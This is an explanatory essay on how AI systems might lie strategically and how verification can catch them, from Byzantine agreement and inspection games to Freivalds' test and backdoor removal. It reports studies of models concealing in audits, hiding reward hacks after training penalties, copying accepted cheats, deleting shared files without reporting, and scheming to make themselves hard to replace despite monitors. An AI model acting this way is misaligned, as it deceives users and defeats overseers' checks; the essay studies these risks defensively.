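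A wrong answer to a science question also doesn't reveal an inclination, because the model may not know the answer. A system that lies knows the truth, or at least could give it, but gives a different answer. Critics also pointed out that randomness can be part of a good strategy. A skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably, and much of that bluffing would count as inconsistency under the split into bias and variance.

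Some critics also doubted the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency. Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and be little evidence about the models. Others complained that the paper's summary emphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent, although consistency stayed the same or improved in most of the experiments on model size.

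The researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had suggested more than they measured and that their blog post had overstated some implications. They had measured only whether errors repeat from one sample to the next. They revised both texts and adopted the narrower term, but maintained that the effect of longer reasoning was very robust and that the effect of size was mixed. In their view, trends measured in real models predict the behaviour of future models better than thought experiments do.

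They also answered the point about deception. Their framework covers this, because a system that consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted would show up as bias. A system whose unwanted goals changed from one run to the next would be less dangerous than one that always pursued the same goal. They made an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake during training. Such goals would cause bias however capable the model became, but the researchers think their tasks contained little of this.

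The reply is right to count a consistent lie as bias, but it doesn't show how common such lies are. The tasks gave the models little reason to lie, so the measured bias was mostly ordinary error. Measuring bias also requires knowing the correct answer. A user who can't check a model's answers sees only how much they vary, which doesn't distinguish a system that always tells the same lie from one that always tells the truth.

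### Liars among the voters

So far the voters have been wrong by accident, although often together. Suppose instead that some of the 101 voters always vote for the wrong answer, while the others are still independent and right 60 percent of the time. The table compares the effect of the always-wrong voters with that of the same number of voters who toss a coin.

| Unreliable voters among 101 | Majority right if they toss coins | Majority right if they all vote for the wrong answer |
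|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% |
| 10 | 97% | 81% |
| 17 | 96% | 49% |
| 20 | 95% | 33% |
| 30 | 92% | 3% |

Seventeen liars, with only a sixth of the votes, are enough to make the majority no better than a coin toss because the honest voters also make mistakes. If the honest voters were right 90 percent of the time, it would take 45 liars.

If honest voters are always right, f + 1 of them can outvote f liars. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give this count for computers that calculate the same function, with f faulty machines and f + 1 good ones making 2f + 1 in all. Tolerating one liar therefore requires three replies, and tolerating ten requires 21.

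This is enough when one person collects all the replies, but not when the participants must agree among themselves, because a liar can tell different participants different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty through a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

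Three generals can't solve this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying about a loyal commander's order, or the commander is a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

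With four generals there is a solution. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal, at most one lieutenant lies, so each loyal lieutenant hears the true order at least twice. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and report truthfully, so they all hear the same three orders and reach the same decision.

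Tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f generals could reach agreement despite f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating ten liars therefore requires at least 31 participants, compared with 21 for a simple poll. The 31 must also relay each other's reports over many rounds.

Unforgeable signatures remove this extra requirement. If a commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the orders and know that he is a traitor. Loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. But signatures guarantee only that everyone acts on the same message. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may still supply meaningless values, and agreement then ensures only that every computer uses the same ones. Similarly, a signed record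 of an AI system's answers would show whether it had told two users different things, but would not expose a lie it had told them both.

### Lies that survive repetition

Asking the same question several times helps against a system that lies at random. If a model gives a false answer to a question one time in ten, the majority of 20 answers is almost always true, and there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 is false and contradicts the rest. If a system tried to disguise its lies as random mistakes, the majority answer would usually still be true unless the system gave the false answer more than half the time.

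If the false answer depends on the question, however, asking 20 times gives 20 copies of it. Averaging left this bias unchanged in o4-mini. Repetition can even make matters worse, because 20 matching answers make the user more confident in the false one. The only remaining benefit of asking again is less random error elsewhere.

A second system can do more if it has different flaws and doesn't cooperate with the first. Suppose one system lies about a question with four options, and another is wrong 5 percent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options. The second system repeats the lie only 1.7 percent of the time, so the user sees a disagreement in about 98 cases out of 100. The user then knows that the answers need checking, though not which one is wrong, and a third independent system would usually settle the matter.

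This calculation fails if the lie matches a mistake that other systems also make. The majority of the 15 models was wrong on about 16 percent of the questions on Colombian law. On those questions, a single lying model could have given the same wrong answer as the majority, and the vote would have supported it.

The size of a panel is also a poor guide to how many of its systems can fail together. If ten members are copies of one model, a single flaw can make all ten lie at once, and it takes eleven reliable members to outvote them. Preventing the copies from communicating doesn't help, because they will give the same answer without coordinating. Using models from different companies is safer, but the same planted web pages may have reached more than one company's training data.

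## What a lie costs when its place is chosen

Asking again, or asking other systems, can reduce the number of false answers, but the harm also depends on which answers are false. A wrong dose on a prescription can kill someone, whereas a wrong date in a quiz does little harm. A strategic lie is a false statement that a system makes because of the effect it will have, rather than by chance or from lack of skill. A system that lies only where it matters most can do great damage even if almost all its answers are right.

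In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are false. Ten of the answers would each do 1,000 units of harm if false, and the other 9,990 would each do 1 unit, so the average is about 2. If chance decides which answers are false, the expected harm is about 10 × 2 = 20 units. If the system places its ten lies on the ten high-stakes answers, the harm is 10,000 units, about 500 times as much. Random errors would do that much harm on average only if about 5,000 answers were false.

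Random errors usually do even less harm than the figure of 20 suggests. About 99 times in 100, all ten fall on ordinary answers and the harm is exactly 10. The other time, one of them falls on a high-stakes answer and the harm is about 1,000.

### How much the choice is worth

Each random error costs the average stake. If a share q of the answers is false, the worst placement puts the errors on the share q with the highest stakes. The advantage of choosing is therefore

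(mean stake of the highest share q) / (mean stake of all answers).

If all stakes are equal, this ratio is 1 and choosing the place gains nothing.

Stakes may also rise gradually instead of jumping from 1 to 1,000. A common model for quantities with a few very large values is the Pareto distribution, in which a stake exceeds x with probability (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest stake. When α = 2, doubling x cuts this probability to a quarter. Setting (m/t)^α = q shows that the highest share q of stakes lies above the threshold t = m × q^(−1/α). The part of the distribution above t has the same shape as the whole, scaled up by t/m, so its mean is t/m times the overall mean. Choosing the highest stakes instead of picking at random therefore multiplies the average stake by q^(−1/α), which is √1,000, or about 32, for α = 2 and q = 0.1 percent.

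| Stakes | 1 percent false | 0.1 percent false | 0.01 percent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 22 | 100 | 464 |
| Ten in 10,000 at 1,000, the rest at 1 | 50 | 500 | 500 |

When stakes are unequal, making lies rarer may not reduce harm in proportion, because the lies that remain can be the most harmful ones. If a fraction q of answers are false and the exponent is 2, the average harm per chosen lie is proportional to q^(−1/2), so the total harm is proportional to √q. Cutting false answers from 1 percent to 0.01 percent therefore reduces the harm from random errors a hundredfold but the harm from chosen lies only tenfold.

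For any stakes with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of choosing is at most 1 + (σ/μ)√((1 − q)/q). The example with ten stakes of 1,000 reaches this limit. For small q, this limit means that choosing adds at most about σ√q to the average harm per answer. The same square root appeared in the bias floor for data when we know only its standard deviation.

### A liar that misjudges the stakes

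To place its lies well, the system has to recognise which answers are high-stakes. Suppose it correctly flags nine of the ten high-stakes answers but also flags 1 percent of the ordinary ones by mistake. It has then flagged about 109 answers, of which only nine are high-stakes. Ten lies placed at random among the flagged answers hit 0.8 high-stakes answers on average, and the expected harm falls from 10,000 to about 840.

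| Ordinary answers mistaken for high-stakes | Candidates | Expected harm of ten lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9,001 |
| 0.1 percent | 19 | 4,700 |
| 1 percent | 109 | 840 |
| 10 percent | 1,008 | 99 |
| No judgement, random placement | 10,000 | 20 |

A small rate of mistakes matters this much because ordinary answers outnumber high-stakes ones by a thousand to one. But a system that mistakes a tenth of ordinary answers for high-stakes ones still does five times as much harm as one that lies at random.

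The system's errors in judging stakes protect the user less when stakes rise gradually, because the answers it wrongly picks usually have high stakes too. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and lies in 0.1 percent of answers, perfect judgement gives an advantage of 32. If about two thirds of the system's estimates fall within a factor of two of the true stake, the advantage is still about 25, and if they fall within a factor of three, it is about 17. The last two figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

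### Why the average score is blind to placement

Both versions of the system in the first example are truthful in 99.9 percent of their answers, so they get the same average truthfulness score. A score that weighted each answer by its stakes would average about 99.9 percent for the version with random errors and 50 percent for the version that chooses where to lie. Computing that score would require estimating the stakes and checking enough of the rare answers that carry most of the weight. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains only one high-stakes answer on average.

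User reports suggest that the stakes of AI failures can be very unequal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. A language model rated 40.7 percent of the reports negligible, 38.1 percent minor, 17.1 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below it, the 121 severe incidents account for about 61 percent of the total harm. The reports are unverified, and people probably post about striking failures more often than dull ones, so the true proportions may be quite different.

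### What a random check finds

Suppose an inspector secretly picks 300 of the 10,000 answers at random and checks them thoroughly. The inspector misses each lie with probability 0.97, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, and the chance of finding at least one is about 26 percent. These figures are the same whether chance or the system placed the lies, because the system has no information about which answers the inspector will pick.

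On average, the check leaves 97 percent of the harm in place in both cases, but that is about 19 for random errors and 9,700 for lies whose places are chosen. Detecting that something is wrong takes a much smaller sample than finding every lie. Checking about 2,600 answers gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lie, while finding all ten with the same confidence takes about 9,950.

When a check finds a false answer, its position helps show whether the errors were placed by chance or by choice. If chance places the errors, a check of 300 answers finds a false high-stakes answer about 0.03 percent of the time. If the system puts every lie on a high-stakes answer, this happens 26 percent of the time, nearly 900 times as often. An inspector who finds even one false answer should therefore ask what depended on it before treating it as an ordinary mistake.

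If the inspector can recognise the ten high-stakes answers, it makes sense to check all of them and spread the other 290 checks over the rest. Lies in the high-stakes answers then never get through, and ten lies elsewhere cause a total loss of at most 10. The inspector has to decide how often to check answers at each level of stakes.

### The inspection rate that removes the gain

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other whether to check. Suppose the system gains v from a lie that nobody checks and suffers a penalty F if a check exposes it. If the inspector checks with probability p, the expected gain from lying is

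(1 − p)v − pF.

This is zero or less when p is at least v/(v + F). *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets up the same calculation for an AI that proposes actions to an auditor, and also allows for the effort of preparing each kind of report. If a convincing lie takes extra effort k, the required rate falls to (v − k)/(v + F). (The condition as printed in the paper adds k where its own definitions require subtracting it.)

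Returning to the example, let the system gain as much from each lie as the user loses.

| Penalty F | Rate for stake 1 | Rate for stake 1,000 | Checks needed, rate fitted to each stake | Checks needed, one rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 918 | 9,901 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 90.9% | 108 | 9,091 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 15 | 5,000 |

With a penalty of 1,000, an inspector who fits the checking rate to each answer's stake would need an average of 15 checks to make every lie unprofitable. Checking every answer at the same rate would take 5,000 checks, because that rate has to be high enough for the answer with the highest stake. If the inspector fits the rates to the stakes, the 300 checks from the earlier example are enough with a penalty of about 34.

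These rates assume that a check always detects a lie. If it detects only 80 percent of lies, the inspector has to divide each rate by 0.8. The required rate rises with the stake, so weak checks become insufficient at the highest stakes first. At a stake of 1,000 and a penalty of 100, the required rate is 114 percent, so even checking every answer doesn't remove the gain from lying unless the penalty rises to 250.

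*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines a related case, in which people fake some of the features an automated system uses to judge them. Detection and punishment affect their behaviour only through the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that follows. Frequent checks with a mild penalty can therefore deter faking as well as rare checks with a harsh one, though the paper shows that the two are not equally good for welfare. It also finds that if the chance of detection depends on the size of a fake, people can do better by spreading it over several features than by concentrating it in one, so an auditor who looks only for large lies may face many small ones.

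The calculation also assumes that the inspector sticks to the announced rate, which can be hard to do. If the system stops lying, every check finds nothing, and the inspector is tempted to skip checks, which makes lying worthwhile again. Suppose a check uses 1 unit of resources and prevents 1,000 units of harm when it catches a lie. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one answer in 1,000 at that stake is a lie. When neither side can commit, in equilibrium the system lies exactly that often and the inspector checks at the rate v/(v + F). A harsher penalty then reduces the number of checks and leaves the number of lies unchanged. An inspector who commits in advance to a slightly higher rate can remove the incentive to lie.

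### What a penalty means for an AI

A dishonest accountant can lose money, a career or their freedom. It is less clear what an AI system can lose. A developer can give it a low reward in training, restrict what it may do, or withdraw it from use. These penalties deter lying only if the system prefers to avoid them, expects a lie to lead to them, and takes that into account when answering. If any of these conditions fails, F is effectively zero, and the table's top row applies.

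The gain v is also uncertain. The system may gain almost nothing from a lie that loses a user 1,000, while a lie that looks harmless may serve one of the system's aims. An inspector should set the checking rate by the system's gain to deter lies, but by the user's loss to limit the damage from lies and mistakes.

Experiments show that current language models can respond to an audit's payoffs, at least when told explicitly what they are. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question and then rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. In a hiring question, for example, the parts might include the candidates' experience, punctuality and race. To check a rating, the researchers replaced that part three times and measured how often the answer changed. The model lost points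 according to the squared difference between its rating and that frequency.

When the choice of which parts to check doesn't depend on the model's ratings, an honest rating gets the best expected score. But a verifier that can't check every part may prefer to check those the model rates as important, and that rewards concealment. For example, if replacing a part changes the answer half the time, the honest rating is 0.5. Three trials can't produce exactly one half, so an honest model loses 0.083 points on average whenever the verifier checks that part. A model that rates every part 0 avoids all checks and loses nothing.

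Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy under this rule for a simulated agent that cares only about its score. The agent falsely reported 36.9 percent of the parts as irrelevant. A bonus for each part reported as important made it exaggerate the influence of irrelevant parts instead. Reserving 10 percent of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the ratings restored truthful reporting in about 98 percent of cases, without adding any checks.

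Five commercial language models then chose among truthful and distorted reports. When the expected payoff was printed beside each option, the models almost always chose concealment if the checks followed the ratings and honesty if the checks did not. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. The inspection formula therefore describes these models well when they are shown the payoffs, but they do not reliably work out the payoffs themselves.

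### Errors that a checker leaves behind

An AI's errors can also end up in harmful places without the AI planning it. Suppose a model in training makes 1,000 false statements, and a checker recognises 900 of them. Each round of training removes 90 percent of the remaining errors that the checker recognises and none of the 100 it misses. After two rounds, nine recognisable errors remain, along with all 100 of the others. The total has fallen by 89 percent, but the share that the checker misses has risen from 10 to 92 percent.

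If the checker misses errors mainly on difficult, high-stakes questions, the remaining errors will be concentrated there, as if an adversary had placed them. Training can make these errors more common if it rewards them.

Google observed something like this after it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning in one of its training runs (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The model's open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61 percent, while the share of its reward hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

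Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also reports that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common over the same run. If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while its behaviour got worse.

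The run was small and did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. Because the penalty fell on mentioning a shortcut, training favoured shortcuts that the model did not mention, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

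Rejecting a cheat may not discourage the next one either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

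Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34 percent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Agents also carried the cheating over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Inspectors who publish the cheats they catch may therefore also teach agents to copy them.

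Asking a system whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

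The last column of the table is hypothetical. It shows the share of the total stake that would be lost if stakes followed a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and each model cheated only on the tasks with the highest stakes. If each model cheated on tasks at random, the expected share lost would equal its cheating rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of total stake lost if cheating fell on the highest stakes |
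|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 79% |

A model that cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, always where it mattered most, would do slightly more harm than one that cheated at random in 8 percent. It would still do far less harm than one that cheated at random in 62.8 percent, so a low rate is valuable even if the cheating happens where it matters most. Gray Swan's averages do not show whether any model's cheating is concentrated in the cases that matter most. Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

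Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating at low stakes is a warning about higher ones. This view has some support, since Anthropic found in August, according to Faisal, that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But good behaviour at low stakes is a less reliable guide to behaviour at higher ones, because a system that saves its lies for high stakes would do well on low-stakes tests, and so might one that recognises when it is being tested.

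### Whether deception follows the stakes

Several experiments have varied what a model stands to gain or lose, or its chance of being caught. Their results point in different directions.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues' *SchemeArena* (2026) put five models, all released by early 2025, into 400 simulated workplaces and measured how often each one schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued an aim other than its assigned task. With no special instructions, the rates were between 22 and 32 percent. Stating what would follow from success or failure, such as the loss of a contract, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Giving the models an explicit long-term goal, such as making themselves hard to replace, had the largest effect, raising the rates to between 74 and 81 percent for the four models with reported figures. Adding the stated consequences to the goal made little further difference.

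Monitoring did not deter the models either. When Ruan and colleagues gave them a goal and a hint and then told them that someone was watching their actions but not their reasoning, scheming rose from 77 to 82 percent in o4-mini, from 71 to 76 percent in o1, and from 63 to 69 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that mentioning a monitor may make the conflict more noticeable and prompt the models to strategize more deliberately. With 400 scenarios, each increase is less than two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent samples, so the result is stronger evidence that monitoring failed to reduce scheming than that it increased it. Telling the models that someone was watching both their actions and their reasoning made little difference.

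The absolute scheming rates in *SchemeArena* are less reliable than the comparisons. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed in a trial run, which inflates the rates. They also used a language model as the judge. On runs that people had labelled, the judge missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03 percent. This is possible only if it flagged every run in that sample, so the figures don't show that it can recognise a run without scheming.

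In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), language models negotiated prices as buyers and sellers. Sellers obtained higher prices when no deception detector was monitoring them, which the paper presents as support for the idea that models lie when lying is profitable. But a detector might also lower the price by helping the buyer, even if the seller lied just as often. A large seller model lied to a small buyer significantly less often than a small seller did, which fits the idea less well because a weak buyer is an easy target. The paper cautions that larger models may just hide their lies better.

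Evidence on whether models deceive more when the stakes are higher is equally mixed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared ratings of the stakes with measures of deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Higher stakes went with more deception in some data sets, but in one about reporting rule violations, the model was more likely to report wider violations. The ratings may also have been circular, because the model that assigned them may have rated a case as high-stakes when it detected pressure to lie. The paper calls the relation "still very unclear".

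*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gathered 5,040 responses to software tasks in English and Chinese. Inducements seemed to make models put finishing the task ahead of constraints they had recognised. They had less influence on whether models would help with openly deceptive requests, and the direction of the change differed between models. The language of the prompt sometimes had a large effect. Qwen3.7-Max engaged in active deception 12.8 percentage points more often in English, while Kimi-K2.6 did so 5 points more often in Chinese. Language should have no bearing on the gain from lying, so a system that weighed gains against risks would have no obvious reason to deceive more in one language than the other. Much of the variation in these models' deception therefore seems to come from how they react to wording.

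These experiments provide good evidence that models deceive and that instructions can make them deceive more often, but little evidence that they reserve their lies for when the stakes are highest. The experiments would also probably miss a model that rarely lied even then. Suppose a model lies in one out of every 1,000 high-stakes cases and never otherwise. A test of 400 high-stakes cases would have about a two in three chance of containing no lies. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, a researcher would need about 3,000 such cases, each realistic enough for the model to behave as it would in real use.

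## Checks that take away the choice of place

Tests on sample cases can miss rare lies, but some kinds of question allow checks that work equally well wherever the errors are. Most of these checks depend on a random choice that the system can't predict, so it can't put errors where they are less likely to be caught.

### Self-correcting programs

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. Warmbrand (2003) summarises their results in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

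Suppose a program is meant to multiply any whole number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keep the last three digits. A tamperer has made it give wrong answers for ten of the 1,000 inputs, or 1 percent, and chose 412 as one of them because a user will need that answer. The correct answer for 412 is 244, but the program gives 999 every time, so asking again doesn't help.

The user can work out f(412) without asking about 412. The function is linear, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) if we keep only the last three digits of every sum. The user picks a random number r from 0 to 999, asks the program for f(412 + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 730, then 412 + r is 1,142, which becomes 142. The program returns 254 for 142 and 10 for 730, and the difference is 244.

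Because r is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs, x + r is too. Each query has a 1 percent chance of hitting a bad input, so the chance that at least one of the two queries does is at most 2 percent. This holds for every x, including 412, and for every choice of ten bad inputs. If the user makes five runs with new random numbers and takes the majority, the result is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, because at least three runs would have to fail.

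Self-correction works because the program's 1,000 correct answers are highly redundant. They are in effect a long codeword for a single number, the multiplier 37. The multiplier 537 gives the same answers for even inputs and different ones for odd inputs, so the two codewords differ in half of their positions. As with binary codes, deliberately placed errors in a quarter of the positions can make the two impossible to tell apart. If fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong, each run is right more than half the time, and enough runs give the right answer almost always.

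The user also needs to know that the program is wrong on only a few inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test picks random x and y and checks whether the program's answers satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). A program that passes nearly every such test agrees with some linear function on nearly every input. One known value, such as f(1) = 37, then shows whether that linear function is the right one.

This assumes that the program does not adapt its answers to earlier queries. Neither 142 nor 730 alone reveals anything about 412, but a program that stores the first query can subtract it from the second, recover 412 and falsify its second answer. The user must therefore run a fixed program without memory, or put the two queries to separate copies that can't communicate.

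The random number must also hide everything the adversary could use to choose its errors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates self-correction with a program that adds numbers modulo n. To find x + y, the user has it compute x + u and y − u for a random u, then adds the two results. In the paper's example, the program errs on a random 15 percent of inputs. An adversary who chose the errors could defeat this version, because the query x + u still contains x. If n is 1,000, a program that fails whenever the first number is 412 is wrong on only 0.1 percent of inputs but spoils every sum in which x is 412. The user can prevent this by masking both numbers with random r and s, asking for (x + r) + (y + s) and r + s, and subtracting the second answer from the first.

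### Freivalds' test

Sometimes detecting a false answer is enough, without correcting it. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. If one of the million entries in the result is false, an inspector who recomputes 1,000 random entries has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

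Let A and B be the matrices and C the claimed product. Freivalds' test picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of these three steps takes at most a million multiplications. For example, take

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 51),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. If r is (1, 1), then A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), which exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the test misses it.

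A correct product always passes, and any false product fails each trial with probability at least one half. Suppose C has a wrong entry in row i and column j, and every element of r except the jth has been chosen. Changing the jth element from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in row i by the size of the error. That difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two equally likely values exposes the error. This holds no matter how many false entries there are or how someone chose them. Twenty trials miss a false product less than once in a million times and need about 6 percent of the multiplications in a full recalculation.

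The system must supply C before it learns r. Otherwise it could put its errors in columns where r has a zero.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Matrix products have a special structure, but in the early 1990s theorists found a way to check any computation by reading a few places in a written proof. A few random checks of an ordinary record would almost always miss a single false step. A probabilistically checkable proof encodes the record so that such a step shows up in many places.

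An early construction combines the two methods above. The record is a string of bits, and each step of the computation has a rule that gives 0 if the step is right and 1 if wrong. The checker tosses a coin for each step and adds up the results for the steps whose coins land heads. If any step is wrong, the sum is odd half the time, for the same reason that Freivalds' test catches a false product half the time.

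Calculating that sum directly would mean reading much of the record. Instead, the proof lists in advance whether the sum is odd or even for every possible selection of the record's bits and of products of two bits, which covers every sum the rules need. The checker can then look up the sum. A dishonest prover could falsify the entry that would expose the lie, but a correct list is a linear function, so the checker can test the list for linearity and use self-correction to work out the entry from two random places. A further test confirms that the products match the bits. The checker reads the same number of places however long the computation is.

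The drawback is the length of the list, since a record of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ selections of single bits alone. Under the PCP theorem of 1992, the length of the proof grows only polynomially, while the number of bits to read stays constant. The encoding uses polynomials. For example, 1,000 values determine a polynomial of degree at most 999, and the encoding might list that polynomial's value at a million points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 999 points, so changing one of the original values changes at least 999,001 of the million listed values.

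*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a related method in which the checker questions two provers who can't communicate with each other. The checker can verify a computation of T steps with an exchange whose length grows as a power of log T. For a trillion steps, log₂ T is about 40, and even 40³ is only 64,000. Researchers have since built dozens of proof systems, and blockchain companies use them, including on Ethereum. A single prover must not be able to change the proof after the checker has chosen where to look, so practical systems often have the prover publish a hash of the proof first.

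These proofs show that a computation followed its rules. If a developer used one to show that a particular language model produced an answer, the proof would be valid even if the answer was a lie planted in the model.

### Removing planted behaviour without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues apply self-correction to models that may contain such lies. In their example, a tax office buys a model that flags possibly fraudulent filings. The model is 90 percent accurate on random filings, but its developer has secretly made it approve everyone on a list of favoured people. Or it might approve any filing whose address has a certain small change of spelling, a secret the developer can sell to tax evaders. Work from 2022 proved that, in some cases, nobody can detect such a backdoor without breaking standard cryptography.

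It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of n measurements, such as a house price that is a weighted sum of 100 features. Masking the input by adding a random r doesn't work here, because real measurements have a limited range. The masked input could fall outside that range, and its distribution would depend on the input the attacker targeted.

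Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line through the targeted input. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range, so the model is probably accurate at both. The two answers determine a linear function along the line, which gives the answer at the targeted input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad points. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the basic method needs no labelled data, whereas learning a new linear model needs at least on the order of n examples.

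This check makes the answers less precise. In a ball with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If the targeted input is at the centre, the two random points are typically about 99 percent of the way to the surface and only about 1 percent of the radius apart. Extending the line through them back to the centre covers about 100 times the gap between them, so it magnifies the model's small errors about 100 times. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the original model must be within $5 on most houses to guarantee a price within $10,000. A refined version magnifies errors somewhat less and stops an attacker from pushing the expected answer up or down, but it assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless and needs some correctly labelled examples.

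The same idea works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line, but the errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. For some functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees, another method cleans the whole model at once. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of features matter, then estimates their weights from trustworthy data. The resulting model is almost independent of the backdoor, because an attacker can't hide the important combinations without making the model inaccurate.

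A user can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a small random sample, so the guarantees don't depend on trusting its developer. However, the true answers must have a particular mathematical form, such as a linear function of the inputs. Whether a tax filing is fraudulent, for example, is unlikely to be a linear function of its entries. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. They describe their theorems as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models.

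### Answers that come with proofs

A model can also supply a proof with each answer. Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and the model answers 6, adding that 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. A short program can check that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the right-hand side, so it can't be larger than 6, and no false answer could pass both checks.

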